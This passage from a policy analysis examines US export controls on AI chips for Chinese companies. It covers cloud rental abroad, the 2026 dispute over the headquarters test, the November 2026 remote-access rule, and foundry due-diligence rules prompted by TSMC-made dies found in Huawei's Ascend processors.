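| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | About 91,000 |

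In the first case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held 80 terabytes each, or 4,800 in total, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers trained their models in Malaysia and took the results home. The Financial Times also reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

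Even the smallest of these clusters was larger than the one DeepSeek used for V3. The reports rely partly on unnamed people and describe chips that companies had installed or reserved, which may not have been in constant use. Still, the reports come from several countries and involve several of China's largest technology companies. Renting was an ordinary way for Chinese developers to use chips they could not legally import, and it was much easier to arrange than smuggling.

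There is less evidence on purchases by subsidiaries. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without a licence requirement. It didn't say whether the purchases came before or after the headquarters test took effect. The subsidiaries drew much more attention in 2026, when officials in Washington disagreed about whether the test still applied to the most advanced chips.

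### Whether the test lapsed

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The memo alleged that nothing now stopped Chinese companies abroad from buying the most advanced American chips. Two days later, BIS published one page of guidance saying that sellers needed a licence for such sales.

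The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The rule added a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to section 742.6. This made the separate headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers redundant for those chips, so BIS removed them from section 744.23. BIS kept the test in that section for the weaker 3A090.b chips and for high-bandwidth memory.

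The rule for an H100 going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore changed as follows.

| Period | Text of the regulations | BIS's position on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Licence under the headquarters test in section 744.23 | Enforced |
| January to mid-May 2025 | Licence under the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 | Sellers did not yet have to comply with the changes |
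| Mid-May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | The same | BIS had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| From 31 May 2026 | The same, until November 2026 | Enforced for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) argues that the May 2025 announcement suspended only the "new compliance requirements" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was not new, because it dated from 2023 and BIS had only moved it to another section.

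This argument is partly right. The regulations continued to require a licence for sales to Chinese subsidiaries, because they required one for sales to everyone, but a seller could not have found the headquarters test by reading the provision. The June 2026 text in eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a licence for 3A090.a chips "to or within any destination worldwide" and does not mention headquarters. Sellers had been told that BIS would not enforce the scheme that created this wording, so they had to guess that BIS would still enforce it against some buyers.

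For a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore, the headquarters test still explicitly covered Nvidia's L40, a 3A090.b chip, but it was uncertain whether BIS would enforce any requirement for a Blackwell chip with about 14 times the TPP. This looks like a drafting accident. BIS moved the stricter half of the test into a rule that the next administration abandoned, and did not move it back.

The doubt arose because BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and then decided not to enforce it. Sellers would have needed a licence for everyone if BIS had enforced the rule, and the 2023 test would have stayed in place if BIS had never issued it. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), from Crowell & Moring's blog CM Trade Law, similarly attributes the ambiguity to the "AI Diffusion Rule rollback".

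The guidance left sellers with a stricter requirement than the original. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that section 742.6 has no knowledge condition. A seller deceived by forged ownership records could therefore break the rule without knowing it, which was not true of the 2023 test. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's claim to be enforcing an old requirement.

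### Eighteen months or twelve

Tech Times put the possible gap at nearly 18 months, counting from the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the period from 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026 is only about twelve and a half months. Even counting from January 2025, when the rule formally took effect, gives only sixteen and a half. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the government had left the gap open for a year, which fits the documents.

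BIS's position was that the licence requirement had applied without interruption since November 2023, and a spokesperson confirmed that it remained in effect. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Trump administration officials privately disagreed. Both positions had some basis, because the legal requirement had continued while BIS's intention to enforce it had been unclear.

Nobody has established how many chips Chinese-owned companies outside China bought through this loophole. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) repeats a claim of hundreds of thousands and suggests that the loophole could explain a 366 per cent rise in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. But American and Malaysian companies were also building large data centres there, so the rise could have happened without any Chinese buyers. At an assumed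 $35,000 each, 200,000 chips would have cost $7 billion. Nvidia's sales were large enough for that sum to go unnoticed, so the claim is possible, but no one has published orders or shipping records to support it.

BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could go on using and servicing their chips until further notice, and it did not try to recover the chips. According to Hogan Lovells, operators might otherwise have worried about a general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. The assurance makes more sense if BIS thought some operators had been honestly confused than if it thought they had knowingly broken a clear rule.

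Beijing criticised the guidance, although lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*. The practical effect on a Chinese developer was limited. Its subsidiary in Singapore could no longer claim to be free to buy Blackwell chips, but the developer could still rent them from another company there.

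### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the renting of computing power in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, calling the control "a logical extension" of the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. A seller now needs a licence for 3A090 chips going to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller.

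BIS still controls the chips, not their rental. The seller needs a licence because of how the data centre will use the chips. This let BIS restrict cloud services without fully abandoning its opinions of 2009 and 2014. Congress had been considering a more direct approach. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

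**What counts as significant.** According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies when access exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000, the limit is 214 chips. All the cases in the table of Chinese developers abroad would exceed it, the smallest by a factor of about three and the ByteDance plan by a factor of about 120.

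The limit is low for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but it still allows large training runs. A developer renting 757 H100s could complete DeepSeek-V3's full training in about 153 days (2.788 million chip-hours ÷ (757 × 24) ≈ 153), compared with less than two months on DeepSeek's own cluster. The rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can rent them.

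A customer could also rent 700 H100s in each of ten places. BIS anticipated this by counting the chips in "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their work as a single system. This rule should cover a developer who connects the ten clusters to train one model, because training requires constant communication between them. It may not cover a developer who uses unconnected clusters to answer users' questions or generate training examples, because each cluster can do that work by itself.

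An operator with several small Chinese customers has to know whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to companies in the plural. For a Malaysian operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms, the relevant total could therefore be 100 chips or 1,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities. Otherwise, one large Chinese tenant could create a licence requirement for chips meant for other customers in the building.

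The 2023 test depended on what the seller knew when it exported the chips. Under a later control, if a data centre starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. BIS also does not apply the usual allowance for foreign-made products that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts, so servers made mostly of Taiwanese parts are not exempt on that basis.

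A foreign operator that is tempted to ignore a US rule about chips it already owns will probably want more of them in a year or two, and BIS can stop the next delivery. This gives the rule some force even where American investigators can't easily inspect a data centre.

To continue their services, data centres that already provided significant computing power to these customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Otherwise, BIS wrote, they will "face future export restrictions". A pending application is not enough. BIS ordinarily has 90 days to act on an application, so an operator who applied on the first day might still be waiting at the deadline. BIS will have to either work faster than usual or tolerate some services continuing without a licence.

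**Case-by-case review.** BIS did not adopt a presumption of denial for remote access. The combination of this policy with the January 2026 change for China gives an odd result. Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 2,000 H100s:

| How the company gets access | Late 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chips go from the United States to its data centre in China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
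| Its subsidiary buys them for a data centre in Japan | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| It rents them from a Japanese company's data centre in Japan | No licence | Licence for the data centre's chips, with case-by-case review |

A subsidiary in Japan now faces a stricter policy than its parent in China, although American and Japanese officials could inspect the subsidiary's data centre far more easily. The milder policy for renting chips is easier to justify, because the owner keeps the chips and can enforce conditions on their use. The January rule for China, which BIS wrote to allow sales of the H200, is inconsistent with the other policies.

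The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show each user. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion helps companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations and which also develop language models.

A company that rents 10,000 H100s for video recommendations can in principle use the same chips for a language model overnight, when fewer people are watching. The operator would have to detect this, and BIS asked in 2023 how an operator can tell what its customer is doing. A contract that allows audits would help. A separate limit on chips for recommendations would be simpler to check, because the operator already knows how many chips each customer uses.

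### How much the new rule is likely to change

Supporters see the rule as closing a long-standing gap. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to bring protections for remote access further into line with the existing controls on shipments. That case is persuasive because BIS justified the headquarters test by citing training by Chinese companies abroad. The test could not achieve its purpose if it kept those companies from owning the chips but let them rent as many as they liked.

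Chinese AI firms can still rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres below the limit without a licence, and a data centre can apply for permission to provide more. The rule is therefore less complete than some descriptions suggest. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that it would "prevent" such access. If BIS grants most applications, the main effect will be that the government learns who is renting what. If it refuses most of them, large Chinese developers will lose one of their best sources of computing power.

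Morrison Foerster also says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The firm advises companies that have to comply with the rule, so it has an interest in defending what they did. But the operators had good reason to think that no rule yet covered them. BIS had told the public since 2009 that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and in 2023 it asked what rule it should write to cover the practice.

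## Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent American AI chips can design its own, but it still needs a factory to make them. Most chip designers have no factory, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule, which BIS widened in 2023, to control what TSMC delivers. The rule works only if the foundry knows what it is making and for whom. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had unknowingly made AI chips for Huawei, by later estimates millions of them.

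### How US rules reach a factory in Taiwan

Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI chip with a TPP of 5,000 from TSMC. The chip never enters the United States and may contain no American parts. TSMC still needs a US licence to deliver it if three conditions hold:

- The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant with a "major component" that is. That means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, even if another country built it.
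- The chip falls under 3A090 or a related entry.
- The chip is going to a destination or company that the rule covers.

Advanced foundries almost always meet the first condition, because all of them use American equipment. The second depends on the performance thresholds. BIS changed the third in 2023. The 2022 rule covered chips going to China and Macau. The revision expanded this to match the wider licence requirement, so it now covers the longer list of countries, as well as companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. If the Shanghai designer asks TSMC to send the chips to the designer's subsidiary in Tokyo, TSMC now needs a licence for that too.

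The 2023 rule also covers chip designs. A company based in China needs a licence to send the technology for making a 3A090 chip from China to a foundry abroad if it developed that technology with the specified US software or technology. A Chinese designer may ignore this requirement, but a foundry has to take it into account if it wants to keep buying American equipment.

### Red flag 19

TSMC knows how large a chip is and which process it uses, but not necessarily how fast it will calculate. The designer sends a file that describes the shapes on each layer of the silicon. Working out the chip's TPP from those shapes is difficult, and the contract may forbid TSMC from trying. Another company may also put several dies in one package, so the product exceeds a threshold that no single die reached.

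Several commenters on the 2022 rule asked for a list of warning signs. BIS added five to its guidance for exporters, and the one numbered 19 concerns AI chips. It applies when a foundry with an advanced production line knows that it is making a chip for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the product will contain both

- more than 50 billion transistors, and
- high-bandwidth memory.

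Such a product probably needs a licence, and a foundry that ignores the warning can't easily claim later that it had no "knowledge" of this.

BIS offered two ways to count the transistors on a die. The foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors that its process can fit in a square millimetre. The result is usually too high, because no real design is packed that tightly everywhere. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million, so by this method an A100 has

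826 × 90 million ≈ 74 billion transistors

Nvidia gives the true number as 54 billion transistors. If the quick estimate is below 50 billion, the foundry can stop there. If it is above, the foundry can run standard design software on the customer's file to get a more accurate count. If the foundry knows that several dies it makes will go into one package, it must add their transistor counts together, but it doesn't have to count dies from other manufacturers.

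A product that meets both criteria may still be legal to ship without a licence. The foundry can ask the customer for more information and establish that the product's performance is below the thresholds. If it can't settle the matter, it can apply to BIS for a licence or for help in deciding whether it needs one. BIS encouraged foundries to try to resolve the warning themselves first.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the warning covers orders from companies whose ultimate parent is in China, but the text of red flag 19 covers only companies headquartered there. An order from a Chinese designer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore falls outside the literal wording, although the licence requirement would still apply to the chip.

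### Biren and Moore Threads

For two Chinese designers, BIS made the decision itself instead of leaving it to the foundry. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) put 13 Biren and Moore Threads entities on the Entity List in October 2023. Biren designs AI chips for data centres, and Moore Threads designs graphics processors. BIS said it listed them because advanced chips can support the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance.

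After the listing, foundries needed a licence regardless of a chip's performance. TSMC could previously have made a chip with a TPP of 500 for Moore Threads without a licence, because 3A090 begins at 1600. Now it needs one, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The two companies also received a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a separate foreign direct product rule to them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the licence requirement for foundries also covers deliveries to anyone acting on the listed companies' behalf.

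A threshold alone might not have been enough to restrict Biren. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that Biren had lowered the advertised interconnect bandwidth of its BR100 chip from 640 to 576 GB/s, just under the 2022 rule's limit of 600 GB/s. Nvidia used the same method for the A800. The listing prevents Biren from avoiding the controls this way, whatever the thresholds are.

But a foundry can't use the list to identify a company that BIS doesn't know about. BIS had evidently identified three of the 13 entities, including Superburning Semiconductor in Nanjing, as part of the two groups, even though their registered names contain neither Biren nor Moore Thread.

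### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In 2020 the United States extended its controls to almost any chip that a foreign factory made for Huawei with American technology. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which summarises Reuters' reporting. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

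The discovery was a surprise partly because the 910B had appeared to be made in China. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, had compared photographs of the 910B's circuits with those of the original Ascend 910 and attributed the newer chip to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

The best-known estimate of the number of dies comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. CSIS qualified their account with "if true". That would be enough dies for a million Ascend 910Cs, a later processor that uses two dies. Notebookcheck reported a higher estimate, enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips.

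Even the lower figure, two million 910Bs, is very large. The 910B has about a third of the H100's computing performance, which implies a TPP of roughly 5,300. Two million of them would equal about 670,000 H100s on that measure. By comparison, the median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000.

However, Huawei could not use the dies immediately. A finished Ascend also needs high-bandwidth memory, and CSIS questioned whether Huawei had enough. Huawei had stockpiled enough for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). In December 2024 BIS made it harder to get more, which was one of the few ways Washington could still limit the use of dies that had already arrived. BIS added the memory to the same foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips, according to Covington's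 *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

### Why the warning did not prevent it

It is unclear how many of the dies left TSMC before red flag 19 took effect in November 2023. The warning was in effect for the rest, but it had several weaknesses, most of which BIS later acknowledged.

The guidance's threshold of 50 billion transistors was too high. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors can meet the thresholds in 3A090. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and is barely above the performance limit of 4800, so a slightly more efficient design could exceed that limit with fewer than 50 billion. For chips below 50 billion, the guidance gave foundries no help in checking what a customer told them.

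A foundry could also easily miss the memory criterion. The original Ascend 910 package combined a processor die, a separate input/output die and four stacks of memory. A foundry that made only the processor die would not see the memory, because someone else added it later. It would have to learn about the memory from the customer, and a customer hiding its purpose would have reason not to mention it.

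BIS had written the warning for a customer that understated its chip's performance. If the published accounts are right, Huawei also hid who the customer was. A correct transistor count would not have revealed the customer's identity, but it might still have stopped the order, because a Chinese designer of a chip that powerful would have needed a licence even without any connection to Huawei.

### From a warning to a presumption

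In January 2025 BIS reversed the default with a rule often called the foundry rule, which requires a foundry or packaging company to treat a logic chip as a 3A090.a chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise. The presumption covers every logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. This includes many ordinary products, such as most recent smartphone processors. The foundry always knows which process it used, so it can tell whether the presumption applies without relying on the customer.

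A foundry had three ways to overcome it:

- **The designer is trustworthy.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Others could count as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
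- **An approved packaging company does the work** and makes the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These increases allow for progress in ordinary chips, unlike the fixed performance thresholds BIS had set.

The new limit of 30 billion transistors is lower in practice, because foundries must estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum density of the process, and can no longer replace the result with a more exact count. On a 7-nanometre process with a maximum density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches the limit at 333 square millimetres. At the density of the A100, a die of that size would have about 22 billion transistors. A 450-square-millimetre die would count as 40.5 billion, which is below the threshold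 for red flag 19 but above the new limit.

Companies headquartered in China cannot become approved designers because BIS reasoned that they might face heavy pressure to give a foundry false information. Sophgo would therefore have needed a transistor count from TSMC or an approved packaging company, covering everything in the final package. If an unapproved company had packaged the dies, the presumption would have stood and TSMC would have needed a licence. This addresses the Huawei case much better than lowering the number in red flag 19 would have. BIS also added 16 entities to the Entity List that month, including Sophgo.

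The weakest part was the status of authorized designers, which a front company headquartered in Taiwan could claim without prior approval from BIS. The foundry had to complete a questionnaire on whether the company seemed legitimate, whether it appeared on US screening lists and whether anyone was paying suspiciously high prices, but a well-prepared front company might pass. The foundry also had to report every quarter what it made for the designer, which would help investigators afterwards.

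BIS had planned to tighten this in April 2026 by requiring authorized designers to apply for approval. Their temporary status would then end 180 days after they applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

### The narrower routes of November 2026

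In its remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, BIS also removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to a South Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), both transistor-count routes are now closed to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in the D groups or the five newly added countries. Only the route for approved or authorized designers remains.

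| | Red flag 19 (November 2023) | Foundry rule (January 2025) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips concerned | More than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory | All logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors | The same |
| Starting point | A licence is likely to be necessary | The chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip | The same |
| How a foundry can clear a Chinese designer's chip | By establishing that it is below the thresholds | By a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company | Apparently not at all without a licence |

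The last entry follows from the two rules together. Chinese designers can no longer rely on a transistor count, and the 2025 rule had already made them ineligible for approval. A designer in Malaysia or Singapore can apply for approved status, but its foundry needs a licence until the designer is approved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 describes the likely target as a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia that divides an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The limit left this possible because a foundry could truthfully attest that each package had 27 billion transistors, and the customer could later mount many packages on one board.

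The burden falls on many chips that have nothing to do with AI. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, and the largest die that its equipment can normally print is about 858 square millimetres. Even that die would count as only 25 billion transistors, so no single 16-nanometre die could reach the limit. A foundry could therefore clear nearly all such chips, provided that it or an approved company packaged them. Nvidia's V100, which 3A090 does not cover, would also have passed. If a Chinese designer ordered an identical chip today, TSMC would have to treat it as a controlled AI chip.

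Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, and Morales warns that this could affect chips for smartphones, televisions and cars (*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). A pause this early may only mean that TSMC's lawyers were still reading the rule. But BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for 3A090.a chips made in Taiwan for Chinese companies, so the pause could become permanent for many customers unless BIS treats ordinary chips differently in practice.

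One source reports that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes. It also says the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS approved in 2025 are Korean.

BIS could have continued to allow dies that are clearly too small to be AI chips, for instance those below 100 square millimetres, while limiting how many each customer could order. A company trying to build an AI processor from such dies would need a suspiciously large number of them and would lose much of their performance in the connections between them. This approach would have left a smaller loophole than the 30-billion-transistor limit while still allowing deliveries of chips for televisions.

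Chinese designers who lose access to TSMC will probably turn to SMIC. The usual objection to broad controls is that this gives SMIC customers and revenue. The shift could also slow Huawei for a time, because phone and car chips would compete with Ascend dies for SMIC's advanced production lines. How long this lasts depends on how fast SMIC expands. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them. If that is right, Huawei will soon have little need for a foreign foundry, and memory will limit its output more than processor dies do.
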